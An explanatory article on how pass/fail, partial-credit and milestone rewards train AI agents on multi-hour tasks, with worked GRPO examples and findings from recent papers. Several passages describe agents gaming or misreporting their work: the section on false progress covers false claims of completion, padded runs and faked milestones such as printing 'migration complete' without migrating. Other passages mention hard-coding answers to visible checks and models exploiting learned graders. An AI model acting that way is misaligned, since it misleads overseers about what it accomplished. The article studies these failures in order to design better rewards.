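# Pass/fail, partial-credit and milestone rewards for training AI agents on multi-hour tasks

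## What are pass/fail, partial-credit and milestone rewards, and how do they train an agent?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, edit files and call other programs, and it uses the results to choose its next action. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, and a program gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. Training then updates the model to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

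Developers have more choice in how to reward long tasks than short tasks with one right answer, because an agent can work for hours and finish most of a long task but not all of it. A pass/fail reward gives credit only for complete success. A partial-credit reward gives credit at the end for the share of the work the agent completed. A milestone reward attaches credit to the moments when the agent reached intermediate goals.

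Agents usually fail to finish such tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. The average attempt took 239 rounds of action and about 89 minutes, with a 90-minute limit. Only 6.4% of attempts reached 95% of the full score, while another 62.8% scored between 5% and 95%.

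### One training step

A training task consists of an instruction, a sandbox and a verifier. The sandbox is an isolated computer environment with the files and tools the task needs. The verifier is the program or judge that inspects the result and scores it.

Suppose an agent is told to move a company's billing service from an old database library to a new one, which would take an engineer about eight hours. The verifier runs 20 hidden checks of the new behaviour. One might confirm that an invoice saved through the new library reads back correctly, and another that the service recovers from a dropped connection. The verifier also runs the tests that the service passed before the migration, to check that existing features such as refunds still work. Programmers call the hidden checks fail-to-pass tests, because they fail on the original code and pass on a correct solution. They call the older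 tests pass-to-pass tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes compiling and testing as the natural main reward for this sort of work, because tests can often verify that the change has preserved existing behaviour.

The agent works in turns. In each turn it issues an action, such as a shell command, and reads the result. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the moment the agent stops or a limit stops it, is a run. (Papers also use "rollout" and "trajectory".)

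Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, 1,000 of which had both kinds of test. Each training step draws 16 tasks and starts eight runs of each. The agent sees the specification but never the hidden checks. When a run ends, the verifier executes the checks on the state the agent left behind and returns a score. The step then updates the model twice, using 64 of the 128 runs each time. The updates change only how likely the model is to produce the text it wrote itself, with the output of its commands serving as context. The next step starts from the updated model, and training took 108 steps in total.

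### From a score to an update

A score of 0.5 is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a run or a turn did than expected. An update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected result.

In group-relative training, it comes from the other runs of the same task. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

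$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect in plain terms: the model grows more like its correct answers and less like the rest.

Take eight runs of the billing migration that pass 20, 14, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 0 of the new checks, with all the old tests still passing. A pass/fail reward gives the first run 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the complete run has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven has −0.38. The run that passed 14 checks and the run that passed none count equally against the actions they contain. Now let the reward be the share of checks passed. The mean becomes 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.29. The complete run has an advantage of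 +1.91, the empty one −1.57, and a run that passed 10 checks +0.17. The same half-finished run becomes slightly less likely under one reward and slightly more likely under the other. (If all eight runs score the same, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that update.)

Under both rewards, plain GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage. If the agent in the complete run spent twenty turns on a useless detour, those turns also get +2.65.

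The older alternative is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished run. Its prediction replaces the group average. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent this way at the Chinese company Tencent. The critic is a full-size copy of the agent's model that outputs a single number instead of text, and the advantage at any point is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 early in a migration run. The agent then gets the connection code working, the prediction rises to 0.48, and the run ends with a score of 0.50. Actions before the rise have an advantage of +0.20, and actions after it have an advantage of +0.02. A good critic can thus give turns different amounts of credit even when the only score comes at the end of the run. It also removes the need for several runs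 of each task, and *T1* used only one.

A critic adds a second model to training, typically as large as the one being trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO avoids this by doing without a critic. A critic's predictions can also be bad enough to do harm. When Yang and colleagues started a critic without preliminary training, subtracting its predictions at first added noise to the advantages. A critic with preliminary training accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in returns once it had settled.

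Whether training works better with a critic depends on how many runs each update uses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks with and without a critic. With 128 or 512 runs per update, the model trained with a critic scored higher on the test benchmarks, by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048 runs, the two methods finished within 0.6 points of each other. Each of these results rests on a single training run, though the same pattern appeared in most of their simulated control tasks and in mathematics. A result about rewards from one training set-up may therefore not hold in another that credits the same reward to the agent's actions differently.

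### Three rewards, two properties

A pass/fail reward is 1 if every required check passes at the end of the run and 0 otherwise. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a reward that is 0 at every step before the last and either 0 or 1 at the last step. It is also called a binary reward or a sparse outcome reward.

Partial credit is also given at the end, but as a graded score for how much of the task the agent completed. The simplest version is the fraction of checks passed. Other versions weight the checks or count them on a fixed scale.

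A milestone reward gives the agent credit at the point in a run when it reaches an intermediate goal. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines a milestone as a change in the environment that completes a subgoal, such as picking up the right object in a text-based household game. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns a task's checks after every turn and rewards the turn by the change in the fraction of checks that pass. In one of its examples, the agent has to set a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the others. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing, but changing the time and switching off the gym alarm each earn credit. If the work alarm is still on at the end, the pass/fail reward for the run is zero.

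The agent receives no reward while it works, and in this method it does not see its progress score either. The training update happens after the run, so a reward "during the run" is only one credited to a particular turn.

Papers often call both partial credit and milestone rewards "dense", but the word covers two independent properties, how many values the score can take and when in the run the credit arrives. Yang and colleagues use "dense process reward" for a count of passing checks that arrives as one number at the very end, and they state that the density refers to the score's resolution, not its timing. The "dense reward" of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is also a graded score from an inspection at the end of the run. Conversely, a single bonus at the turn where the billing service first compiles against the new library would come early but have only two possible values.

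The table shows the reward each method gives a migration run that passes 10 of the 20 checks and breaks none of the old tests. The milestone reward here adds 1/20 when a check starts to pass and subtracts it if the check later fails.

| Reward | Possible totals | When the credit arrives | Pay for 10 of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 2 (0 or 1) | End of the run | 0 |
| Partial credit | 21 (0, 0.05, 0.10 … 1) | End of the run | 0.5 |
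| Milestone | 21 (0, 0.05, 0.10 … 1) | The turn at which each check starts to pass | 0.05 per check, 0.5 in all |

This run receives the same total reward under partial credit as under the milestone reward. The two train the agent differently only if the training method takes into account when rewards arrive, for instance by giving the turn that fixed the connection code a larger advantage than the turn after it.

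The number of values a reward can take matters even when all credit comes at the end. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 tasks that have both a pass/fail score and a graded one. Averaged over 15 models, the pass/fail score was 0.221 and the graded score was 0.653. The difference shows how much partial progress a pass/fail score leaves out, but it doesn't establish that training on the graded score would work better, because the scores are measurements of existing models.

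Tests of existing behaviour need a separate rule, because if they counted as ordinary checks, an agent could raise its score by breaking one old function and adding two new ones. Mehta and colleagues prevent this with a gate, a condition that a run must meet to earn any reward. In their scheme, a run that passes all 12 requested checks but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0. With the same gate, a migration run that passes 10 new checks but breaks refunds earns no partial credit. For a milestone reward, the developer has to decide whether a late breakage also cancels the reward for earlier milestones.

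### Where the question came from

Researchers first compared feedback on results with feedback on steps in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school problems. Feedback on the final answer alone produced nearly the same rate of wrong answers as training on human-written solution steps, 23.5% against 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when the models learned directly from final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 human labels of individual steps to train a model that grades solutions to harder problems. Choosing among many attempts at each problem, this grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more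 than a grader trained on final answers. The researchers did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show what a model would learn from such a reward.

Developers then moved towards rewarding outcomes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with fixed rules that checked answers and format, and avoided learned graders of either kind because models had found ways to exploit them. Long agent tasks have revived interest in intermediate feedback, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists several reward models built for agents' steps. In the mathematics work, human labellers judged whether a step of reasoning was correct, whereas milestone checks like those Ma and colleagues use test whether something in the sandbox has changed.

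### Unfinished work and false progress

A migration run can end at 10 of 20 checks because time ran out or because the agent stopped. In an early handback, the agent returns an unfinished task with time remaining. A false finish is an early handback in which the agent wrongly judges a nearly complete task to be done, for example by declaring the migration complete at 17 checks without testing a dropped connection. The verifier gives the same score whether the agent gave up, misjudged its work or ran out of time, unless the developer treats these endings differently. Mehta and colleagues, for instance, exclude runs that hit a length limit from the update.

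Current models often misjudge whether they have finished a task. Li and colleagues used software that checks each claim that a task is finished and sends the agent back to work if the claim is wrong. Of all these claims, 92% came in runs that never passed. An agent can make dozens of claims in one run, so this figure exaggerates how many runs would end wrongly. But the first claims also came early. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, first claimed to be done after a median of 7 minutes, while its median time to a solution was 24 minutes.

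An agent can also go wrong by continuing to run. Padding is extra turns or output that raise the reward or prolong the run without advancing the task, such as rerunning the same passing tests for an hour. A fake milestone is a state or message that triggers intermediate credit for work the agent hasn't done. For example, if a milestone check looks only for the log line "migration complete", the agent can print that line without doing the migration.

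A developer who wants an agent to finish eight-hour jobs therefore needs to find out which reward trains the agent to keep working instead of handing back an unfinished task, and which rewards lead it to pad its runs or produce progress that isn't real.

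## Why does pass/fail reward often teach nothing on long tasks?

In group-relative training, a task adds nothing to an update if all its runs score the same. Under a pass/fail reward, this happens when every run fails or every run passes. On long tasks, every run often fails because complete success is rare.

### The chance that a group gives no signal

Suppose each run of a task passes with probability $q$, independently of the other runs. All $G$ runs in a group then pass with probability $q^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-q)^G$. The chance that the group gives no signal is the sum:

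$$P(\text{no signal}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

If each run succeeds with probability $q = 0.1$, a group of eight runs will almost never all succeed, but all eight will fail with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$, so 43% of groups give no signal. This share rises quickly as success becomes rarer.

| Chance that one run passes | No signal with 8 runs | No signal with 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
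| 0.1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 97% |

Mehta and colleagues use this formula to argue for partial credit. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, use the all-fail term to argue for rewarding progress during the run. They put an open-weight model's pass rate on long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower before any such training.

In *Selective Rollout* (2026), with groups of eight on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, about 40% of the runs in a training batch had zero advantage. The share can be much higher on coding tasks. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 software tasks by difficulty for a model with 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 99.4% of its runs on the 342 easy tasks and no more than 0.5% on the medium and hard ones. At those rates, at least 95% of groups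 of eight would give no signal at each difficulty level.

The pass rate falls as tasks get longer. If a task has ten stages and the agent gets through each one half the time, it completes all ten with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about once in a thousand runs. An agent that succeeds at 90% of stages still finishes a fifty-stage task only once in about 200 runs. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this model to derive how many groups of runs it takes, on average, to get a first success. For the ten-stage task and groups of eight, it takes 128 groups, or just over a thousand runs. The calculation assumes that one failed stage ruins the run. Real agents can often repair a failed stage, so their pass rate falls more slowly, unless a time limit leaves no room for repairs.

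Training can then fail to improve the model. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with pass/fail reward alone, using groups of 24. On their test of computing and mathematics tasks, the model fully solved the task in 6% of attempts both before and after training.

### Signal and noise as tasks grow longer

A group with one success does give a signal, but a noisy one. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) worked out how the noise grows with task length in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They studied the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. This ratio is the average of the estimated gradient divided by the estimate's standard deviation. If the ratio is 0.1 for one run, training has to average about 100 runs to raise it to 1.

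Their theorem describes a task with $n$ sub-problems, some of which may be prerequisites for others. The agent makes one attempt at each, one per turn. Every attempt works with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and a sub-problem counts as solved only if its prerequisites are solved too. The contributions of different turns to the gradient are also independent. Up to constant factors, the results are:

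| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio of one run |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Partial credit at the end of the run | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Credit at each turn, every sub-problem depends on the one before | constant |
| Credit at each turn, independent sub-problems | $\sqrt{n}$ |

The pass/fail result follows from the rarity of success. A run succeeds with probability $p^n$, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $p^n$, and its standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of $p^n$. Dividing one by the other leaves $p^{n/2}$. The number of runs that training must average therefore grows like $1/p^n$. At even odds per sub-problem, going from 10 to 20 sub-problems multiplies that number by 1,024 under pass/fail reward and by 2 under partial credit. (The partial-credit result needs further conditions on how the sub-problems depend on each other. Both a chain and a set of independent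 sub-problems meet them.)

Partial credit at the end does worse than credit at each turn because the same final score weights every turn, so luck on one sub-problem adds noise to the credit for all the others. The proof uses the raw score, whereas GRPO subtracts a group average first. If the sub-problems are independent, subtracting the average would remove much of this noise, so the theorem may overstate the gap between the two. The subtraction would hardly help pass/fail reward, because its average is already close to zero on a long task.

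Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated task in which they needed more than 12 million samples to observe one success.

### Progressive point matching

The remedy uses one reference solution per task. A language model extracts intermediate results from the solution, such as a lemma in a proof, and records how they depend on each other. During training, a judge model reads the run up to the end of each segment and counts how many of these results the agent has reached. The reward for the segment is the increase in the count.

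If the reward simply counted intermediate results, a run that collects many of them and never answers could earn more than a run that finds the answer by another route. Fu and colleagues therefore count a result as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, so a run that reaches the final answer gets credit for all $n$ results, whatever its route. The segment rewards add up to the final count, so the total is $n$ only if the run succeeds. If some behaviour always solves the task, the optimal behaviours under both this reward and pass/fail reward are exactly those that always solve it.

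This guarantee covers only perfect behaviour. Suppose a task has ten results, and agent A always reaches nine but never finishes. Agent B finishes 80% of its runs and reaches nothing in the rest. Under pass/fail reward, B earns 0.8 on average and A earns 0. If the reward is instead the number of results reached, A earns 9 and B averages 8. An agent that can't yet solve the task reliably may therefore learn to collect results at the expense of finishing. Fu and colleagues describe a related case, in which the token limit is too low for any run to finish, so the best behaviour is to maximise partial progress.

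Tests of the method used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on generated maths problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations. Both versions of point matching in the table also included the pass/fail reward.

| Success rate after training | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pass/fail | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, one score at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
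| Point matching, credit per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Pass/fail reward worked well on the short problems but barely worked at 16 operations. At 24, a graded score at the end did no better than pass/fail, and only per-segment credit helped. But point matching also needed the pass/fail reward here. Without it, success at 24 operations fell to 6.3%, close to the untrained model's rate. Fu and colleagues found that the pass/fail reward helps the model learn to format its answer and give it within the token limit.

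Point matching also provided a training signal on competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 16 attempts. Pass/fail training left the success rate at 0.4%, while point matching raised it to 3.5%. About 95% of the runs were usable for training, compared with 0.2% under pass/fail. On a set of easier problems, the advantage mostly disappeared. Point matching scored 45.9% on held-out problems and pass/fail 44.1%, and pass/fail was ahead on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Point matching also had a side effect that matters for early handback: with a longer token limit, under which the model could sometimes finish, it began to guess the answer and stop early.

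All these experiments used small models on puzzles and mathematics. The method assumes that an agent can't lose progress, which is reasonable for a proved lemma but not for software, where an agent that has moved the billing service's refund code can break it an hour later.

### Wrong blame within a run

Pass/fail reward in group-relative training also assigns credit badly when some runs succeed. All actions in a run share one advantage, so training makes correct steps in a failed run less likely along with the mistakes, and detours in a successful run more likely along with the useful steps. If the agent correctly connects the billing service to the new library but fails because it later deletes a table it needed, training makes both actions less likely.

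Hou and colleagues give an example from a real repository, where writing an empty array caused a division by zero. In one failed run, the agent reproduced the error and inspected the right function, but fixed only one of the ways to trigger the error. Its fix passed 471 existing tests and one of the two new ones, and the run earned a reward of 0. All the other runs failed too, so this one had no effect on the model. If another run had passed, training would have made both the correct diagnosis and the incomplete fix less likely.

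When successes are rare, most of the update penalizes steps in failed runs, including correct ones. *HPO* (2026) observes that negative advantages then far outnumber positive ones, and reduces their weight. This protects correct steps in failed runs but also weakens the correction of real mistakes.

Over enough runs, much of the wrong blame cancels out, because correct steps appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones, while harmless detours appear about equally often in both. Wrong blame therefore mainly adds noise, which does the most damage on long tasks, where there are few successes to average over. In the household game, Wang and colleagues found that at the peak, more than 40% of actions repeated in identical situations received advantages of opposite sign in different runs.

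### Why developers still use pass/fail reward

Pass/fail reward gives an agent credit only for the result the developer wants, as far as the checks capture it. It also prevents the agent from offsetting failure on one part of the task with success on another. If each of the 20 checks on the billing service instead earned 0.05, an agent could make up for skipping two hard checks, such as recovery from a dropped connection, by passing two easy ones. Under pass/fail reward, an agent that leaves out the recovery code gets no reward. Mehta and colleagues wanted the same protection for existing features, so their partial-credit reward includes a gate that is in effect a pass/fail rule for the old tests.

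Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that partial credit is an imperfect stand-in for success, because it can reward progress on an approach that will never work. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with pass/fail reward on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Its success rate on the standard test rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. When they replaced the pass/fail reward with the share of tests passed, the success rate was 1.8 points lower, a small difference given that they trained each variant only once. A similar recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, although they also gave a reward of −0.2 to runs that crashed, timed out or left no usable patch.

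Pass/fail reward can train agents on tasks that take dozens of turns. Whether it works on harder tasks depends on how well developers can restore the missing training signal.

### Can developers restore the signal?

Training on easier tasks first can raise the pass rate on hard ones, if the skills carry over. Mehta and colleagues put their 1,000 repository tasks before the 700 terminal tasks because the untrained model passed the repository tasks slightly more often. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that only groups of attempts with mixed results produce a gradient. A hard task therefore still gives no signal if it needs something the easy ones never required, and easy tasks stop giving one once the agent always passes them. In the AppWorld runs, the hardest tasks gave a signal for longest, and leaving them out lowered the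 final result by 6 points.

**Discarding uninformative groups.** An update averages over all runs in the batch, so if half of them have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large. Discarding those runs restores its size but adds no information about the tasks that the agent fails. It can also require many extra runs. At a pass rate of 1%, filling a batch with 16 informative groups of eight runs takes about 207 groups, or more than 1,600 runs. Hu and colleagues point out that this is practical on medium-length tasks, where all-fail groups are rare. On long tasks, they are most common at the start of training, when a signal would be most useful.

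**More samples.** Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 runs. At a pass rate of 5%, 81% of groups that size are informative, compared with 34% of groups of eight. Their final result was 16.4 points lower with groups of eight, though that variant also had only a quarter as many runs to learn from. Their untrained model already passed 22.8% of its runs under the training limits, and all-fail groups disappeared within about ten training steps. When successes are rarer, groups must be much larger. For 80% of groups to give a signal, a 1% pass rate requires 160 runs per group, and the task with ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success, requires about 1,650. Each further stage doubles the number. Larger groups also make a lone success more influential. Its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 5.6 in a group of 32, while each failure gets −0.18. That one run therefore dominates the group's update, which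 reinforces its detours along with its useful steps.

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can train the model to copy successful runs by a stronger model. Hou and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning alone, using pass/fail reward in both cases. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.2% to 15.9% with reinforcement learning alone and to 24.4% with imitation first. For a stronger starting model, the gap between the two methods was only 1.5 points. Imitation requires a teacher that can already do the task, and it doesn't change how later training divides blame among the steps of a run.

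Hou and colleagues also tried a more targeted form of imitation. When all runs in a group fail, a stronger model picks a point in one of them and writes three short corrections. The model in training then continues three times from each correction. In the division-by-zero example, one correction led to no successes, another to one and the last to three. The model learns to imitate only the corrections that led to success, with more weight on the better ones. This raised the pass rate on the hard training tasks from 0.2% to 15.4%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 6.4%. The method also limits how often correct steps are wrongly penalized, because those before the chosen point receive no penalty.

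Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, used the pass/fail result only to filter runs. They trained their agent first by imitation, then on tasks that went from shorter to longer. Finally, they had it attempt more tasks and trained it to copy its own successful runs. This last stage raised average success in three simulated environments from 85.2% to 88.2%. Filtering avoids penalizing correct steps in failed runs, but the agent still copies the detours in successful ones and has nothing to copy if every run fails.

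A **critic** can give a failed run a nonzero advantage even if all other runs of the task failed too. Suppose it predicts a final reward of 0.30 until the agent deletes the table and 0.05 afterwards, and the run scores 0. If the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, as in the T1 runs, the deletion gets −0.30, but so do the correct steps before it, and later actions get −0.05. Methods that compare each prediction with the next one can assign most of the negative advantage to the deletion itself, provided the predictions are good. In practice the benefit varies. In Wang and colleagues' milestone study, a method with a critic beat GRPO on long tasks in the household game with a 7-billion-parameter model but lost to it with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

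Some methods try to assign credit more finely without a critic, by comparing actions that different runs took in the same situation. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) shows that these comparisons also give zero advantage when every continuation ends with the same reward. A critic learns from the rewards of past runs, so if none of them has ever passed, it eventually predicts 0 everywhere and the advantages disappear too.

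## How is partial credit for unfinished work calculated?

What an agent learns from partial credit depends on the formula. If the developer counts the checks differently, the ranking of two unfinished migrations can reverse.

### The share of checks passed

The simplest formula divides the number of checks passed by the number of checks. If a task has $N_F$ checks of the requested behaviour, and $F_j$ is 1 when check $j$ passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is

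$$R = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

Tests of existing behaviour don't belong in this average. If the billing service has 100 old tests and the developer averages them with the 20 new checks, an agent that does nothing passes all the old tests and scores 100/120, or 0.83.

Mehta and colleagues take the share over the new checks only and multiply it by their gate. With $P_i$ as the result of old test $i$, the reward is

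$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{every } P_i = 1\right] \cdot \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

A run earns 0 if any old test fails. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of new checks it passes, so a run that passes 3 of 12 earns 0.25.

In this example, four runs of the migration pass 19, 18, 10 and 2 of the 20 new checks, and the run that passes 19 also breaks refunds. The table gives each run's reward and group-relative advantage.

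| Run | Pass/fail: reward | Advantage | Plain share: reward | Advantage | Gated share: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 checks, breaks refunds | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.98 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 18 checks | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.84 | 0.90 | +1.47 |
| 10 checks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| 2 checks | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.49 | 0.10 | −0.77 |

No run is complete, so pass/fail reward leaves the model unchanged. The plain share gives the highest advantage to the run that broke refunds, so training reinforces that run most. With the gate, that run has the lowest advantage of the four, below a run that did almost nothing. The gate also lowers the group's average from 0.61 to 0.38, so the half-finished run's advantage changes from negative to positive, although its own reward stays at 0.50.

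A gate discards information, because a run that breaks one old test gets the same zero as a run that breaks all of them. A gate also requires reliable tests. If each of 100 old tests fails at random in one in a thousand runs, almost 10% of runs lose their whole reward through no fault of the agent.

How often the gate matters depends on how often agents break existing behaviour. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in real repositories, Mehta and colleagues found that every old test still passed in 84% of the untrained model's 83 failed runs, so a gate would have cancelled the credit for roughly one failed run in six. Their 700 terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so the reward there is the plain share.

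### A share of tests is not a share of requirements

One DeepSWE task listed 20 requirements for a change to FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. The eighteenth was a component that tracks requests and has two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The untrained model built nearly the whole feature but defined these two as standalone functions instead of methods of the component. All 16 tests that called them failed, and the other 121 passed.

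The run met 95% of the requirements but passed only 88% of the tests, because this one requirement accounted for 16 of the 137 tests. The reward for each requirement therefore depends on how many tests the author happened to write for it. The error here was easy to fix, yet it reduced the reward by about 12%. A requirement that takes hours to implement could just as easily have a single test, and missing it would reduce the reward by less than 1%.

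A developer can correct this by grouping tests into subtasks and choosing how much each subtask counts. Li and colleagues score the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench with a weighted mean:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score on subtask $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. If each requirement is one subtask, all subtasks have equal weight, and a subtask earns credit only when all its tests pass, the FastAPI run would score 0.95.

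Some subtasks are scored pass/fail, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others are scored on a scale, so a reproduced figure gets 1 if it is within tolerance of the original and less as the error grows. For games and repeated audits, the score can be the fraction of episodes in which the agent succeeded, so that one lucky success doesn't earn full credit.

The weights are equal by default, but Li and colleagues give more to the final goal where they think a task needs it. They put most of the reward on hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, and little on the public checks, which cover file formats and a few simple examples. An agent that hard-codes answers to the visible examples therefore scores poorly. A weighted mean still lets an agent make up for a missed final goal with other subtasks, so the developer has to decide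 how much reward an almost finished job should get.

### The same reward for every check, on every task

A share also treats half of a small task like half of a large one. Yang and colleagues argue that passing 10 of 20 checks can take much more work than passing 2 of 4, and that the two should not earn the same. Their reward for T1 divides the number of passing checks, $P$, by a constant:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

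The first run then earns 0.5 and the second 0.1.

They chose 20 because about 90% of their 15,000 training tasks have 20 or fewer checks. The median task has 4 checks and the largest has about 35. Completing the median task therefore earns 0.2, which is less than passing 5 of 20 checks on a larger task earns. Completing the largest task earns about 1.75. They keep the divisor fixed because dividing by the highest count in each batch would change the scale from step to step, and the critic would have no stable quantity to predict. One extreme run could also change every other run's reward.

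The argument depends on the assumption that checks represent similar amounts of work. Yang and colleagues designed their tasks to meet it and gave harder tasks more checks, though they call it an approximate principle. That assumption would not hold for the FastAPI tests. The 16 tests that depend on where two functions are defined would together be worth 0.8, four times the reward for completing a typical T1 task.

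Whether the constant matters also depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group of runs on the same task, so $P/20$ and a plain share give identical advantages. T1 used one run per task with a critic and didn't normalize the rewards, so tasks with more checks had more influence on the model. The scale would also matter in the agent training that *GLM-5* (2026) describes, which subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

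If the verifier's report on individual checks is missing or unreadable, the T1 reward falls back to pass/fail, so a solved task never scores zero. This makes rewards inconsistent, because a completed four-check task earns 0.2 with a readable report and 1 without one. In a preliminary test, 93% of sampled tasks produced usable reports.

An earlier version of the reward used the share of checks but reserved most of the credit for finishing. With $T$ as the number of checks and $b$ as the pass/fail result, it was

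$$r = \max\left(b,\; 0.4\,\frac{P}{T}\right)$$

A migration run that passes 19 of 20 checks earns 0.38 under this rule, and a run that passes all 20 earns 1. Under the later rule, the same runs earn 0.95 and 1, so the final check is worth no more than any other.

### A ladder of stages

All these formulas give zero to a run that passes no checks. If a weak model rarely passes any, its scores are as uninformative as pass/fail scores. Sijwali and Saha (2026) met this problem in *SecureCodeRL* with small models on programming puzzles that require exact input and output. About 60% of the failed programs gave wrong output, 25% printed nothing, and the rest timed out, crashed or had memory errors. A common mistake was to compute a value and never print it.

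Their reward gives credit for stages that come before a correct answer:

| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program has a syntax error | 0 |
| It parses as valid Python | 0.2 |
| It runs without an error | 0.4 |
| It prints any output | 0.6 |
| It passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

A program that only lacks its print statement now earns 0.4, while one with a syntax error earns 0. But a program that prints a random word earns 0.6, and passing every test adds only 0.4 to that. The ladder thus puts more than half of the reward on conditions that a useless program can meet. (In training, this score made up 60% of the total reward, and a security scan of the code made up the other 40%.)

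The evidence that the ladder helps is very weak. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote programs that parsed 60% of the time, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. It was also the only version to pass any tests, and it did so on just one problem. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the starting model, with 15% and 25% of programs parsing. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot study and list a direct comparison with pass/fail reward as future work.

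For the billing migration, a ladder might reward the agent first for code that compiles, then for a service that starts, then for a working database connection. These stages would help an agent that can't yet pass any check, but an agent that already passes ten checks would learn nothing from them.

### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Counting all tests equally can also direct training towards tests the model already usually passes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Binary*, using competitive-programming problems where a model writes a complete program and can revise it after seeing test results. They call a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in their main dataset, over 90% of the tests were easy for an 8-billion-parameter model before training. In two other datasets, this was true for 58% and 57% of the problems.

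A test that every program passes has no effect, because it raises each score and the group's average equally. But if there are many tests that most programs pass and some fail, a program can beat the average by passing a few more of these easy tests than the others, while progress on a hard test barely changes its score. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, or 82% of all the tests. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, or 50%. If each hard test has about four times the weight of an easy one, A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85, because there are ten times as many easy tests.

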